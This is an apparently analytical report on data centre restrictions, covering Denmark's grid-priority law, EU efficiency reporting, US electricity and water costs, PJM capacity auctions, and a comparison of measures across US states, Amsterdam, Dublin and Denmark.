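Parties holding 80% of seats backed the plan, according to the Reuters list that Allwork.Space carried in August. That is about 143 of the Danish parliament's 179 seats. The energy ministry's (Klima-, Energi- og Forsyningsministeriet) announcement, *Bredt flertal har stemt for akutplanen for elnettet* (2026), quotes supporters from the Red-Green Alliance on the left to the Danish People's Party on the right. The Social Democrats, Nawa's Social Liberals, the Socialist People's Party, the Moderates, the Conservatives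 and the centre-right party Venstre also supported it.

These parties want different things from the law. Nanna Bonde of the Socialist People's Party said that without it, global technology companies' data centres could block public transport and district heating. The Red-Green Alliance welcomed the law for putting Danish homes first and data centres last. Venstre and the Conservatives accept the priorities only as a temporary measure. The Conservatives secured regular reviews of the rules, including one in 2027, so the law could change well before the grid has enough capacity for everyone.

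The data centre industry objects that the government is reversing its own policy. Invest in Denmark, the state's investment office, spent more than a decade promoting the country to data centre companies and helped attract Apple, Facebook and Google. Henrik Hansen, who heads the trade association Datacenterindustrien, called the new priorities somewhat paradoxical and blamed ministries for working in isolation, according to B.T.'s *Danmark lokker datacentre til men nu skal nye bagerst i elkøen* (2026). Companies that bought land because of that campaign have a fair complaint, but the government can hardly keep promising newcomers grid capacity it has run out of.

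KL, which represents Denmark's municipalities, supported the bill but said that it mainly shares out scarce grid capacity and does little about the causes of the shortage. Troels Ranis of the Confederation of Danish Industry made the same point in November, saying "we can't prioritise our way out of an electricity grid that is too small". Both are right that the law adds no capacity, but new high-voltage lines take years to build, and under any system somebody has to go without in the meantime.

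### Energinet's decisions in November

Energinet resumed allocating capacity on November 13. It had room for category 1 and expected to connect the vast majority of category 2, according to B.T.'s *Virksomheder kan igen blive tilsluttet det pressede elnet* (2026). Two and a half weeks later, it turned away categories 3 and 4 until it expands the grid or finds new ways to connect them. Acting chief executive Søren Dupont Kristensen said he could not promise concrete solutions in the short term. Energinet had warned in May that some very large connections could take five to ten years.

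The priority rules had an effect within weeks. Energinet had capacity to allocate in November, and under a first-come, first-served system some of it would probably have gone to data centres near the front of the queue. Amsterdam's ban, by contrast, changes little before the early 2030s because the Dutch grid is already full.

The best prospect for data centres may be a connection that the network company can interrupt at busy times, similar to the option Texas offers. *300 projekter står i kø til elnettet* (Gelbjerg-Hansen, 2026) reports that managers at the network companies Cerius-Radius and N1 consider it crucial to get approval to interrupt flexible customers.

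The parties gave network companies a year to develop such arrangements. At the 2027 review, the parties will discuss whether the minister should be able to force the companies to submit the arrangements for approval. Interruptible connections would suit some data centres much better than others, because an operator could pause AI training for a few hours more easily than a payment system or a chatbot with millions of users.

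Batteries could also make better use of existing lines, so their low priority looks odd. Kristensen himself said they had great potential in a system that relies increasingly on wind and solar power. But a battery that charges when the lines are already full worsens congestion, so its value to the grid depends on who controls it and when it charges.

*Energinet slår fast* (Børding, 2026) reports that Energinet gave category 2 capacity to 15 projects with batteries built beside renewable power plants, with 600 MW for feeding power into the grid and 400 MW for drawing it. Data centre developers in Denmark have no equivalent so far, whereas Dublin's new policy lets developers get a connection by providing generation or storage.

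The law may also face a legal challenge. EU electricity law requires grid operators to use objective criteria and not to discriminate between users. A developer could argue that a 70 MW data centre strains the grid no more than a 70 MW factory. Denmark could reply that the factory's connection replaces fossil fuels, while the data centre's demand is new. This distinction is reasonable, but it would be weaker if the factory were only expanding.

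Finland is considering a similar rule that would move data centres above 10 MW to the back of the queue and give smaller ones priority. A public consultation on the proposal opened on October 9.

### What data centres must report under EU law

The EU has regulated data centres directly since it revised its Energy Efficiency Directive in 2023. Each member state has to write a directive's requirements into its own law, and Denmark's government included the data centre rules in a bill mainly about universal phone chargers. A presentation on that bill, Udvalget for Digitalisering og It's *Lovforslag om universalopladere til mobiltelefoner m.v*, gives May 15, 2024 as the date by which operators had to be able to comply.

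The reporting duty covers data centres with at least 0.5 MW of installed computing equipment, a hundredth of New York's threshold. Every year, operators must report their energy and water use, how much waste heat they reuse and how much of their energy is renewable. The duty has exceptions for defence and civil protection. The EU's public database shows only aggregated figures, so a town cannot use it to check how a developer's other sites perform.

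Two of the main indicators are ratios:

power usage effectiveness = total energy used ÷ energy used by the computing equipment

water usage effectiveness = litres of water used ÷ kilowatt-hours used by the computing equipment

At a site with a power usage effectiveness of 1.5, cooling and other overheads use half as much energy as the computers do. Reporting both ratios is useful because cooling involves a trade-off between water and electricity. But neither ratio measures how much computing a site does or whether anyone needs it. A huge data centre can score well and still overload the local grid.

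Many operators ignore the duty to disclose their energy use. Stan (2026), in *EU tells Big Tech*, reported in June that only 36% of data centres had done so. Operators with good results may also be more willing to report them, so the published averages could make the industry look more efficient than it is. Officials need to know how existing data centres perform before they can set any future minimum standard.

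The directive also requires data centres above 1 MW to reuse their waste heat, unless they can show that this is not technically or economically feasible. That exception could cover many sites far from homes or a district heating network.

### The September measures and the delayed label

In September 2026, the European Commission presented further rules for monitoring data centres' energy and water consumption. It left minimum performance rules for 2027, according to Euronews' *EU moves to curb energy and water for data centres* (2026). An inefficient data centre can comply with monitoring rules by reporting its poor results, but minimum performance rules would require its operator to improve it or face a penalty.

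The Commission had also planned a sustainability label to let customers and local officials compare data centres, but by June a dispute over nuclear power had delayed it. Nuclear power emits very little carbon but is not renewable, so a data centre that runs on French nuclear power would do well on a label that rewards low emissions and badly on one that rewards renewable electricity. Massachusetts and Ireland have already made opposite choices on nuclear power in their own rules.

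The label seems to have progressed since June. Euronews' German report on the September measures mentions a sustainability seal, and its Portuguese coverage in November mentions a new rating system. It is unclear how the Commission resolved the nuclear dispute, or when data centres will have to display a rating.

| EU measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Annual reporting of energy and water use | Law |
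| Reuse of waste heat above 1 MW, where feasible | Law |
| Further monitoring rules | Presented by the Commission in September; unclear whether in force |
| Sustainability label | Planned; delayed as of June |
| Minimum performance rules | Planned for 2027 |
| Tripling of data centre capacity | Policy aim, not binding |

National governments, regulators and network companies still decide whether a data centre gets or keeps a grid connection. None of these measures changes that, so Denmark can rank data centres last and still comply fully with the EU's efficiency rules.

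### Whether the EU can triple capacity and meet its climate goals

The EU wants to triple its data centre capacity within seven years to narrow the gap with the United States and China, according to Euronews' *What is the EU doing to regulate data centre expansion?* (2026). Capacity would have to grow by about 17% a year, well above the 10% growth in Irish data centres' electricity use in 2025.

Those who see a conflict with the EU's environmental goals point to the extra electricity, water and land. Efficiency rules can offset only part of this. If computing triples while average power usage effectiveness improves from 1.5 to 1.2, total electricity use still rises to

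3 × (1.2 ÷ 1.5) = 2.4 times its current level.

More efficient chips could do the same computing with less electricity, but the EU's aim is about capacity, and operators have tended to use better chips to do more computing.

EU Energy Commissioner Dan Jørgensen thinks data centre expansion and climate goals can be compatible. He told Politico that AI companies were welcome in Europe if they committed to the EU's energy, climate and environmental goals, which means supporting renewable and nuclear power over fossil fuels and reusing waste heat. On the same day that Energinet turned new data centres away, Kristensen said that having them on Danish and European soil was becoming more important for independence. If Europe refuses data centres, companies may instead build them in countries with dirtier electricity and weaker rules.

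Jørgensen's conditions would work best where the grid has room and developers pay for new clean power. They are less convincing where data centres compete with other users for the same lines. In the example above, a data centre that gets the 70 MW could buy wind power for every hour of the year, and the factory would still burn gas because it had no grid connection. The data centre's label would not include the factory's emissions.

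The EU could meet its target while Denmark, Amsterdam and Dublin restrict new sites, because the target applies to the EU as a whole and some regions have more spare grid capacity than others. Meeting it would be harder if Finland and other countries follow Denmark, or if companies insist on building near existing hubs. Most of what Jørgensen asks of companies is voluntary under EU law until the minimum performance rules take effect.

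## Evidence on electricity, water and the effects of restrictions

Data centres use a modest share of electricity and a tiny share of water in most countries, but they cluster, so the strain on one grid or water system can be severe. Until 2024 their growth probably lowered electricity rates for the average US household. It has since added billions of dollars to costs on the grid that serves much of the eastern United States. Researchers know much less about what restrictions achieve, because nobody appears to have systematically tracked whether developers moved, shrank or redesigned blocked projects.

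### Data centres' share of electricity demand

The newest official US estimate comes from the *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a government-funded research centre. It estimates that data centres used 192 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity. The researchers counted shipments of servers and chips, estimated how much power each device draws, and added cooling and other overheads. The United States has no comprehensive statistics on data centres' consumption, according to *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026), a report for the US Congress, so even the figures for past years are estimates.

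The European Commission's *Strategic Roadmap for Digitalisation and AI in the Energy Sector* (2026) gives a share of about 2.5% for Europe. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, publishes the most widely used world figures, including those in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*.

| Area | Latest share of electricity | Expected by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.7% in 2024 (192 TWh) | 11.8% (649 TWh), with a range of 9.5–15.3% |
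| European Union | About 2.5% | Capacity of 28,000 MW, up from 12,000 MW in 2025 |
| World | About 1.8% in 2025 (485 TWh) | About 3% (950 TWh) |

The 1.8% is calculated from the IEA's figures for total demand. It is consistent with the agency's estimate of 1.5% for 2024, in *Energy demand from AI*, and a think tank's figure of nearly 2% for 2025, reported by Storrow (2026) in *Data centers' global power consumption jumps 17%*.

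Data centres account for a larger share of growth in electricity demand than of total demand, at least in the United States. They were responsible for around half of the increase in US electricity consumption in 2025, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*. Worldwide, they accounted for about 70 TWh of the 800 TWh increase. American utilities had planned for a decade of nearly flat demand, so a sudden increase from one industry was bound to cause more trouble there than in countries that were already expanding their power systems quickly.

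The forecasts for 2030 depend on details that nobody can yet observe well. If AI servers that answer users' requests draw more power when idle and run harder than Smith and colleagues assume in their main case, their forecast for US consumption rises from 649 TWh to 782 TWh. They also left out major changes in regulation or grid power availability, so the forecast does not show what would happen if many more governments restricted construction.

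National averages also don't show where restrictions make most sense. In 2024, 15 states accounted for 80% of the electricity used by US data centres, and Virginia was the only one where data centres used more than a fifth of the state's electricity. In Ireland they use 23%, about nine times the EU average.

### How a new data centre changes other customers' bills

A household's electricity rate covers the cost of generating and delivering power. Much of that cost is fixed. A substation, for example, costs almost the same whether it runs at half or full load. A new customer who uses spare capacity can therefore lower the average cost for everyone, while one who needs expensive new equipment can raise it.

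Suppose a utility has costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 million MWh, so its average rate is $100 per MWh. A data centre then plans to buy another million MWh a year. The table shows the new average rate if all customers share the costs equally.

| Yearly cost of serving the data centre | It uses 1 million MWh | It uses only 500,000 MWh |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $95 | $100 |
| $150 million | $105 | $110 |

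Other customers save money only if serving the data centre costs less per MWh than the previous average, and the saving disappears if the data centre uses only half the expected power. *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (2026) describes how regulators may later let utilities recover the resulting shortfall from existing customers.

A regulator can prevent this by giving data centres their own tariff. If the data centre in the example had to pay its $150 million however much electricity it used, everyone else would still pay $100. Minimum payments and deposits work similarly. But utilities traditionally pool the costs of power plants and high-voltage lines, then divide them among customer groups according to each group's demand at peak times, so it can be hard to identify which costs one data centre has caused.

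New demand can also raise wholesale prices, whoever pays for the connection. The most expensive power plant needed at a given moment generally sets the price paid to every plant, so all buyers pay more when a data centre's demand brings a costlier plant into use.

### US bills up to 2024

Comparing electricity prices in states with many and few data centres can mislead, because developers may choose states where they expect power to stay cheap. In *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026) tried to avoid this problem by using the length of interstate highway planned for each state in 1947 to predict where data centres would grow, presumably because the same corridors now attract fibre-optic cables and development. They argue that, after accounting for each state's population and economic output, the plan affects today's electricity prices only through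 data centres. They then estimated how prices responded to the part of data centre growth that the plan predicted.

One study found that a 10% increase in a state's data centre capacity lowered residential electricity rates by about 0.4%. The average residential customer lived in a state where capacity grew by 160% between 2019 and 2024, and the study estimated that this growth left rates 6% lower than they would otherwise have been.

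The direction of this result is more convincing than its size. The highway plan predicts data centre growth only moderately well, but a statistical test designed for weak predictors still rules out a price increase. States with more planned highways may also differ in ways that population and output do not capture, such as their mix of industries. Two of the three researchers work at the Electric Power Research Institute, which gets much of its funding from electricity companies, and those companies benefit from selling more power.

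Other research has produced similar findings. Lawson and colleagues cite a Berkeley Lab analysis of 2019–2025, which found that prices generally fell in the states where data centre demand grew most. Utilities' spending on the grid, mostly to replace old equipment and protect against extreme weather, did more to raise prices. Rhodium Group's *Caught in the Current* (2026) also links growth in demand with lower prices nationally. DeCourcey and Saraswat reached a similar conclusion about data centres in an analysis for the Edison Electric Institute, the utilities' trade association.

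Rhodium Group makes an exception for PJM, as do DeCourcey and Saraswat. PJM is the grid operator for all or part of 13 states, including Pennsylvania, Virginia and New Jersey. Watten and colleagues warn that supply shortages could reverse their result, and this seems to have happened in PJM.

### Rising costs in PJM

The price in PJM's capacity auctions, which pay power plants to be available, was $28.92 per megawatt per day for the year starting in June 2024 and $269.92 for the following year, according to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026). It has stayed above $320 in the three auctions since, and would have gone higher without temporary price caps.

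PJM's capacity auction for 2027/28 ended 6,623 MW short of what PJM considered necessary for a reliable supply, and data centres were a large part of the reason. *Capacity Markets for Large Loads under Supply-Chain Constraints* (2026) reports that large new users, nearly all of them data centres, added more than 5,000 MW of demand to the auction.

PJM's independent market monitor estimates how much data centres add to auction costs by calculating what the auctions would have cost without them. According to Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026), data centres accounted for $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion total in the latest auction, for 2028/29. That brought their share over four auctions to $29.4 billion, the figure Pennsylvania's governor cites in his order.

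These costs are now reaching customers. Data centres' effect on the capacity market made up $10.48 per MWh, or 9%, of PJM's wholesale power price from January to July 2026, Utility Dive (2026) reported. For a household that uses 11 MWh a year, this comes to

11 MWh × $10.48 ≈ $115 a year,

if its supplier passes on the full amount. The monitor's figure excludes any effect on the price of the electricity itself or on transmission charges.

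Utility Dive reports that $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion in capacity costs attributed to data centres in PJM's December 2025 auction was for sites not yet built. PJM has to buy capacity in advance, so if its forecasts include projects that never open, customers still pay for the capacity bought to serve them. Texas's audit and its rules against duplicate requests address that problem more directly than a local moratorium does.

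### Forecasts for 2030

Lawson and colleagues compare two forecasts of what data centres and cryptocurrency mining could add to US electricity costs. Researchers led by North Carolina State University projected that average costs would rise by 6–29%, depending on the scenario, and by up to 57% in some regions. A Carnegie Mellon University team projected an 8% rise in generation costs by 2030. That would raise household bills by less than 8%, because bills also cover delivery.

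A detailed model of Texas helps explain where such increases come from. In *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026) placed 371 announced data centre projects, which would together draw 38,900 MW by 2030, at their reported locations on the ERCOT grid. They calculated the cheapest combination of new power plants, batteries and lines that could serve the projects, then calculated the effect on household electricity costs from May to October.

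In the main case, household electricity costs rise by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour, or $16.40 for a home that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours in a month. Higher wholesale prices cause 68% of the increase, and charges for new transmission lines cause the other 32%. With weather from other years, the increase ranges from 1.28 to 2.26 cents.

Making developers pay for transmission would therefore remove only about a third of the increase. The Texas governor's June directive on infrastructure costs addresses that third. New York's unsigned act would also charge data centres for their effect on wholesale prices. The Texas results suggest that this disputed provision could matter more to households than the rules on connection costs.

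The model's results also give some support for a pause. If all 371 data centres connected before anyone built new plants or lines, unmet demand would equal roughly a tenth of the electricity supplied. But connecting fewer data centres would not shrink the increase in household bills proportionally. With a quarter of the announced data centres, the wholesale part of the increase would be 0.67 cents, compared with 1.12 cents for all of them.

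All these studies concern the United States, where the cost to households dominates the debate. Amsterdam, Dublin and Denmark restricted data centres mainly because their grids were running out of capacity, and paying a higher tariff does not let a developer connect to a line that is already full. Measurements of grid capacity are much less disputed than forecasts of household bills.

### Water at data centres and at power plants

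*Water & Data Centers*, a July 2026 paper from the Water Foundation, a US environmental charity, puts data centres' direct water consumption at 17–19 billion gallons a year. It also cites 211 billion gallons for the water power plants consumed in 2023 to generate data centres' electricity. The 17 billion and 211 billion figures come from the previous edition of the Berkeley Lab report, Shehabi, Smith and colleagues' *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, which gives them as 66 billion and 800 billion litres.

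Direct water use for on-site cooling was 5.6 billion gallons in 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Water* (2026), and roughly tripled over the next nine years. The Water Foundation expects it to reach 60–110 billion gallons by 2030.

The indirect figure depends on the mix of power plants in each region, because a gas or nuclear plant with cooling towers consumes far more water than a wind farm. It is also less certain, because estimates of this kind can change greatly depending on whether they include evaporation from hydroelectric reservoirs. Most of that evaporation would occur without data centres. Since 2024, Berkeley Lab has also slightly lowered its estimates of data centres' past electricity use, which would reduce the indirect figure a little.

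Nationally, direct consumption is tiny. Americans withdraw roughly 322 billion gallons of water a day from rivers, lakes and aquifers, by the US Geological Survey's count for 2015. Data centres' 17 billion gallons a year come to about 47 million a day:

47 million ÷ 322 billion ≈ 0.015%.

It is fairer to compare data centres' water use with national consumption, meaning the water that is withdrawn and not returned to its source, which is perhaps a third of all withdrawals. Data centres' share is then about 0.05%. The Congressional Research Service puts the share at approximately 2%, which is hard to reconcile with its own figure of 17 billion gallons. Even adding the 211 billion gallons used at power plants would raise the share to only about 0.6%.

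### Why one town can still run short

Water is expensive to move, so a national surplus is little help to a dry county. The Congressional Research Service cites an IEA estimate that a 100 MW data centre in the United States directly consumes about as much water as 2,600 households. That would be hard to notice in a city of a million homes, but it would equal more than half of household water use in a town of 5,000 homes.

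Data centres that cool by evaporation need the most water on hot afternoons, when residents are also watering their gardens and reservoirs may be low. Water companies have to build enough pumps, pipes and treatment plants to meet demand on the busiest day of the year. Municipal systems supply 97% of the water that US data centres use, so other customers may share the cost of any added capacity.

Two thirds of new US data centre construction since 2022 has been in areas with high water stress, according to the Water Foundation, because companies prioritise cheap land and power. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) gives Newton County, Georgia, as an example of the consequences for residents. Water rates there are due to rise by 33% over two years. The increase came after data centre construction began, but that timing alone does not show how much rates would have risen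 anyway because of old pipes or a growing population.

A rule against evaporative cooling would protect a town's supply but could increase water consumption elsewhere. Dry cooling usually needs more electricity, and at the national average, generating a data centre's electricity consumes about 12 times as much water as cooling it on site. If a site with average water use switched to dry cooling and its electricity consumption rose by more than

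17 ÷ 211 ≈ 8%,

total water consumption would go up. That could still be a good exchange if the data centre is in a desert and the power plant is beside a large river. The evidence therefore favours water rules that depend on the basin and the cooling design, such as Massachusetts's demand that developers show there is enough water for existing users. It gives little support to a statewide halt on grounds of water alone.

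### Emissions, backup generators and noise

The IEA expects data centres' carbon emissions to double to around 350 million tonnes in 2035, which would be about 2% of emissions from the world's electricity sector. It says the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. But video generation and AI agents can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text answer, so total consumption keeps rising.

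Data centre operators in the EU report that 87% of the energy they use is renewable, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres*. The figure covers only the roughly 770 sites that complied with the reporting duty, so the true share may be lower.

Some American developers are turning to their own gas plants because grid connections are slow. The IEA expects such plants to supply 15,000–27,000 MW of data centre demand by 2030, mostly in the United States. To keep the supply reliable without the grid, developers would need to build 30–70% more generating capacity than the data centre uses. A grid restriction that still allows these plants may therefore increase local pollution, which is the main issue in the lawsuit over xAI's turbines near Memphis.

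Backup generators normally run only for tests and emergencies, but that could change as governments ask data centres to use grid power more flexibly. In January 2026, US Energy Secretary Chris Wright encouraged grid operators to have large users switch to backup power as a last resort in a grid emergency. This would help prevent blackouts, but people living near diesel generators would breathe more exhaust, often during a heatwave when the air is already bad.

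Measurements of exhaust and noise around data centres are much harder to find than figures for electricity. *Beyond PUE* (Sultana and Ahmed, 2026) tried to assess the local effects of three disputed facilities in Illinois from public data. It found that outsiders could not get much of the information needed without a formal audit contract. The industry's standard efficiency ratios leave out noise.

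Lack of data is a reasonable argument for requiring developers to measure noise and emissions before and after they build. It is a weaker argument for a permanent ban, because noise falls with distance and officials can set limits at the edge of a site.

### How much investment opposition has disrupted

Public opposition has delayed or stopped about $42 billion of data centre investment in Europe and $77 billion in the United States, according to the consultancy STL Partners. The News International's *Data centre backlash hits $42bn of Europe projects* (2026) reported the figures in October without explaining how STL Partners calculated them or what period they cover. Other estimates for the United States differ widely.

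| Source of the figure | Area and period | What it includes | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL Partners | Europe, period not given | Delays and cancellations | $42 billion |
| STL Partners | United States, period not given | Delays and cancellations | $77 billion |
| Sultana and Ahmed, citing an earlier estimate | United States, 2025 | Delays and cancellations to which local opposition contributed | $156 billion |
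| Water Foundation | United States, January–March 2026 | 20 projects cancelled after local campaigns | $41.7 billion |

The largest figure is twice STL Partners' American total, although it covers only one year. Delays probably explain much of the difference. A $10 billion project that opens six months late can add $10 billion to a total of disrupted investment, even if the developer eventually spends the full amount. The amounts also come largely from developers' announcements, which tend to describe a project at its full planned size.

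It is also hard to know which projects would have succeeded without opposition. Lawson and colleagues note that Goldman Sachs expected only 50–60% of the US data centre capacity scheduled for the next one to two years to open on time. Developers run short of equipment, power and money, and a company that had lost its main customer might blame local opposition instead.

Even the higher estimates are small compared with the industry's spending. The IEA puts the largest technology companies' capital expenditure at more than $400 billion in 2025 and expects it to grow by 75% in 2026, to about $700 billion. STL Partners' American total is 11% of that. Opposition can keep a data centre out of a particular town, but so far it has not come close to stopping the industry.

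The four totals include projects that developers abandoned after protests or lawsuits, so none of them measures the effect of government restrictions alone. They also leave out projects that developers never proposed because a moratorium was in force.

### Whether projects move, shrink or improve

To measure displacement properly, researchers would need to compare places that adopted restrictions with similar places that did not, and track individual developers between them. No such study appears to exist yet. Most of the American measures are less than a year old, and companies often hide their identity while they look for land. Amsterdam has the longest record, but developers had other reasons to build in the surrounding municipalities.

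Power is the main constraint on where companies can build data centres, according to *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* (2026). A town that restricts them despite having spare grid capacity will therefore probably lose projects to other places with power. A ban would probably displace fewer projects where the grid is full.

Moving a project can solve a noise or water problem without lowering electricity bills much. Zhou and colleagues tested the effect on prices in Texas by modelling 5,000 MW of new data centres at each of six locations in turn. With the necessary power plants and lines built, the average wholesale price rose by $4.10 to $4.60 per MWh wherever the data centres went. If a developer leaves one Texas town for another, households in both towns will pay about the same increase as if it had stayed.

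But the effect on the grid itself depended heavily on location. With no new plants or lines, adding those data centres in Houston left 34,500 MWh of demand unserved over the season, while adding them at Childress, a small town in north-west Texas, left 18.7 million MWh unserved. This supports restrictions that vary with local grid capacity, as Dublin's new policy is supposed to, over uniform statewide ones.

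Restrictions can also move data centres towards people with less power to object. Participants in a Georgia study, *The Infrastructure Equation* (2026), worried that wealthier neighbourhoods could organise quickly to block projects, leaving poorer and minority communities with the noise and traffic. Their concern does not show where projects went, but it is a good reason to prefer statewide standards to hundreds of separate town votes.

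Electricity markets cross state lines, so a state can bear costs from data centres it never approved. Data centres' effects on resources and electricity customers are now large enough that Congress may want a greater role, according to Legis1's summary of a Congressional Research Service report of September 3, 2026.

There is better evidence that conditions can improve projects. In Texas, forecast peak demand for summer 2026 was 4.6% (3,700 MW) below the 2025 peak, because grid operators could cut the supply to more data centres in an emergency. Building gas plants beside data centres could also limit the rise in household bills. In the Texas model, it reduces the increase in household electricity prices from 1.64 to 0.92 cents per kilowatt-hour, but it puts more gas plants near the communities that host the data centres.

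Requiring data centres to bring their own power can also affect neighbouring markets. *Capacity Markets for Large Loads under Supply-Chain Constraints* models two regions resembling PJM and New York that compete for the same scarce equipment. In the model, the requirement can correct for PJM's capped prices, which keep data centres from facing the true cost of capacity. But if New York is also short of power, it may end up with fewer new plants.

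### Jobs and tax revenue

Data centres have few permanent staff, but the economic case against restrictions is stronger than that suggests. *Data Center Agglomeration* cites 2026 research on US counties that received their first large facility, which found that total private employment rose by 3.5–5% over five to six years, with larger gains in construction and information services. In a county with 20,000 private jobs, that would mean 700 to 1,000 more jobs.

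This is well above the 150 permanent jobs that developers promised in Jay, Maine, and presumably includes jobs in construction, at suppliers and at businesses where workers spend their wages. Some of these jobs may disappear when construction ends. Counties that already had a dense economy or attracted several data centres did better, so a remote town with a single site would probably gain less than the average.

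Tax revenue is the other main benefit, such as the $5 million a year that Monterey Park gave up. But in Texas, sales tax exemptions for data centres are due to cost the state billions of dollars, while the towns that host them collect property tax. A town council that weighs only its own revenue against local noise and water problems will tend to approve projects that cost the state money. Repealing the exemptions would remove that distortion without stopping anyone from building.

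## How the US states and European cities compare

The Dublin row below describes the policy that replaced the freeze, and 1 MVA is about 1 MW.

| Place | Who decided | Point of intervention | Size threshold | Duration | Main exemptions | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Governor | State environmental permits | 50 MW | Until the state finishes its study; target of one year | Research, education, medicine, manufacturing; applications already complete | In force |
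| Maine | Legislature, then governor's veto | State and local permits | 20 MW | About 18 months | None for the Jay project | Vetoed |
| Texas | Governor and grid operator | Grid connection | 75 MW | Until the audit's eligibility check is complete | Factories; sites that stay off the grid | In force; audit report due December 10 |
| Pennsylvania | Governor | State permits and a tax exemption | Above 25 MW | No end date | Developers can decline most conditions | In force |
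| Massachusetts | Governor | State permits | Above 25 MW | No end date | Some college, medical and research sites | In force; payment level due by December 31 |
| Monterey Park | City council and voters | Land use | None | Until voters repeal it | Probably companies' own server rooms | In force |
| Amsterdam | City council | Land use | Above 2,000 m² and above 5 MVA | At least until 2030 | Early applicants; Weesp | In force |
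| Dublin | Energy regulator | Grid connection | 1 MVA | No end date | Applications from before December 12, 2025, which stay under the 2021 rules | In force; under court challenge |
| Denmark | Parliament | Grid connection | Large consumers that could strain the grid | No end date; review in 2027 | Critical functions such as health care | In force; no capacity for most new data centres |

The European measures are mostly national energy policy, so "European cities" is a loose label for them. Amsterdam's is the only one of the three that a city decided on. Ireland's energy regulator and grid operators imposed the Dublin freeze, and its replacement applies to the whole country. Denmark's law is also national.

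### A 60 MW data centre in nine places

Suppose a company applies in December 2026 to build a 60 MW AI data centre. It has no earlier application or promise of grid capacity, wants an ordinary grid connection, and needs an air permit for its backup generators. The table shows how each measure would affect this project and a 15 MW version of it. "Can proceed" means only that the measure does not stop the project. The developer would still need the usual approvals, and a town might have its own moratorium.

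| Place | 60 MW | 15 MW |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Waits, probably until at least mid-2027 | Can proceed |
| Maine | Can proceed | Can proceed |
| Texas | Can proceed | Can proceed |
| Pennsylvania | Can proceed with conditions, or more slowly without them | Can proceed, but not on the fast track |
| Massachusetts | Needs a community agreement and new clean electricity | Can proceed |
| Monterey Park | Banned | Banned |
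| Amsterdam | Banned, except perhaps in Weesp | Banned unless the building is very compact |
| Dublin | Can apply if it provides generation or storage | Same, on a smaller scale |
| Denmark | No grid capacity | Probably no grid capacity |

The Texas result is the most surprising, because Texas has by far the longest queue of the US states in the table. But it also has the highest threshold, and a 60 MW project already in the queue in August would have needed only to answer the audit's questions.

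In New York, the developer could avoid the halt by cutting the design's capacity by 18%, to 49 MW. In Maine, the project can go ahead only because the governor vetoed a bill that would have made it wait until November 2027.

Massachusetts and Dublin both allow the project on demanding terms. The site draws 42 MW on average, which is 70% of its maximum. If Massachusetts wind turbines averaged 30% of their maximum output over a year, like the Irish ones in the earlier example, the developer would need 140 MW of them. In Dublin it would need 112 MW of wind turbines plus a gas plant of about 54 MW. The Dublin rules help the grid more at peak times, but the Massachusetts developer also has to win over the host community.

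New York, Pennsylvania and Massachusetts would treat the smaller project differently from the larger one, because all the state thresholds are above 15 MW. Even Maine's bill would not have restricted it. The New York legislature's unsigned act would not halt it either, because the threshold for the halt is 20 MW, but the act would require it to use some renewable electricity from 2030. Hodgson Russ thinks Governor Hochul will probably veto that act by the end of the year. In Pennsylvania, the developer might still have to accept the state's standards to get the sales tax exemption.

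The answer in Amsterdam depends on the building. A 50 MW data centre typically covers at least 150,000 square feet, according to the law firm Cuddy & Feder, or 3,000 square feet per megawatt. At that density, the smaller project would need

15 MW × 3,000 = 45,000 square feet, or about 4,200 m².

That is twice Amsterdam's limit. A developer might halve the floor space by packing AI servers densely, and so avoid the automatic ban, but the grid would still have no spare capacity.

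Dublin's top tier starts at 10 MVA, so the 15 MW site faces the same rules as the larger one. It needs a quarter as much generation, about 42 MW in all. Denmark ranks projects mainly by purpose, so the commercial site's smaller size would do little to improve its place in the queue. Finland's proposed 10 MW cut-off would also put it at the back.

None of the five American states would halt the smaller project, but all three European places would restrict it. The American thresholds cover the very large AI projects that provoked the opposition and exempt smaller operators. Land or power lines are so scarce in Amsterdam and around Dublin that even a 15 MW data centre matters.

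High thresholds also let companies avoid restrictions by splitting a project into smaller sites. Four 15 MW sites in four New York towns would use as much electricity as the 60 MW project, but the halt would not apply to them. Splitting a project would also avoid the permit conditions in Pennsylvania and Massachusetts. This would suit a company that answers users' requests better than one that trains models, because training needs chips close together. It would not help near Dublin, where each site would still be in the top tier.

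### Who decided, and how quickly

Going by the American entries on the Reuters list, governors and voters seem to be responsible for most US restrictions. Governors made the final decision on every state measure in the table, and voters adopted Monterey Park's ban.

Most US restrictions come from local councils and county boards. Stan reported in August that more than 500 towns and counties block or restrict data centres. Loudoun County, Virginia, which has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centres, joined them in September, according to DCD's *Virginia's Loudoun County board votes to pause new data center applications* (2026). By early November, voters had decided only 47 ballot measures. Governors and state legislators have been more cautious than local governments, and Aton found them hesitant to follow New York.

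In Dublin, planners and grid operators largely made the decisions, and the Irish regulator acted under its own powers. In Amsterdam, planners wrote the zoning plan and an elected council adopted it. In Denmark, parliament approved the order of priority, and Energinet, the grid company, applies it. Texas has more in common with Dublin than with New York because its grid operator enforces the pause by withholding connections, but unlike in Dublin, an elected governor ordered it.

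American governments acted within months, but some European governments moved at comparable speed. Monterey Park went from a temporary moratorium to a permanent ban in 132 days, Massachusetts turned its voluntary framework into a binding order in 75 days, and Pennsylvania's governor took about six months to make his voluntary standards binding. Denmark went from an emergency plan to a law in force in 105 days, including a parliamentary vote. Amsterdam's first moratorium, in 2019, took effect immediately.

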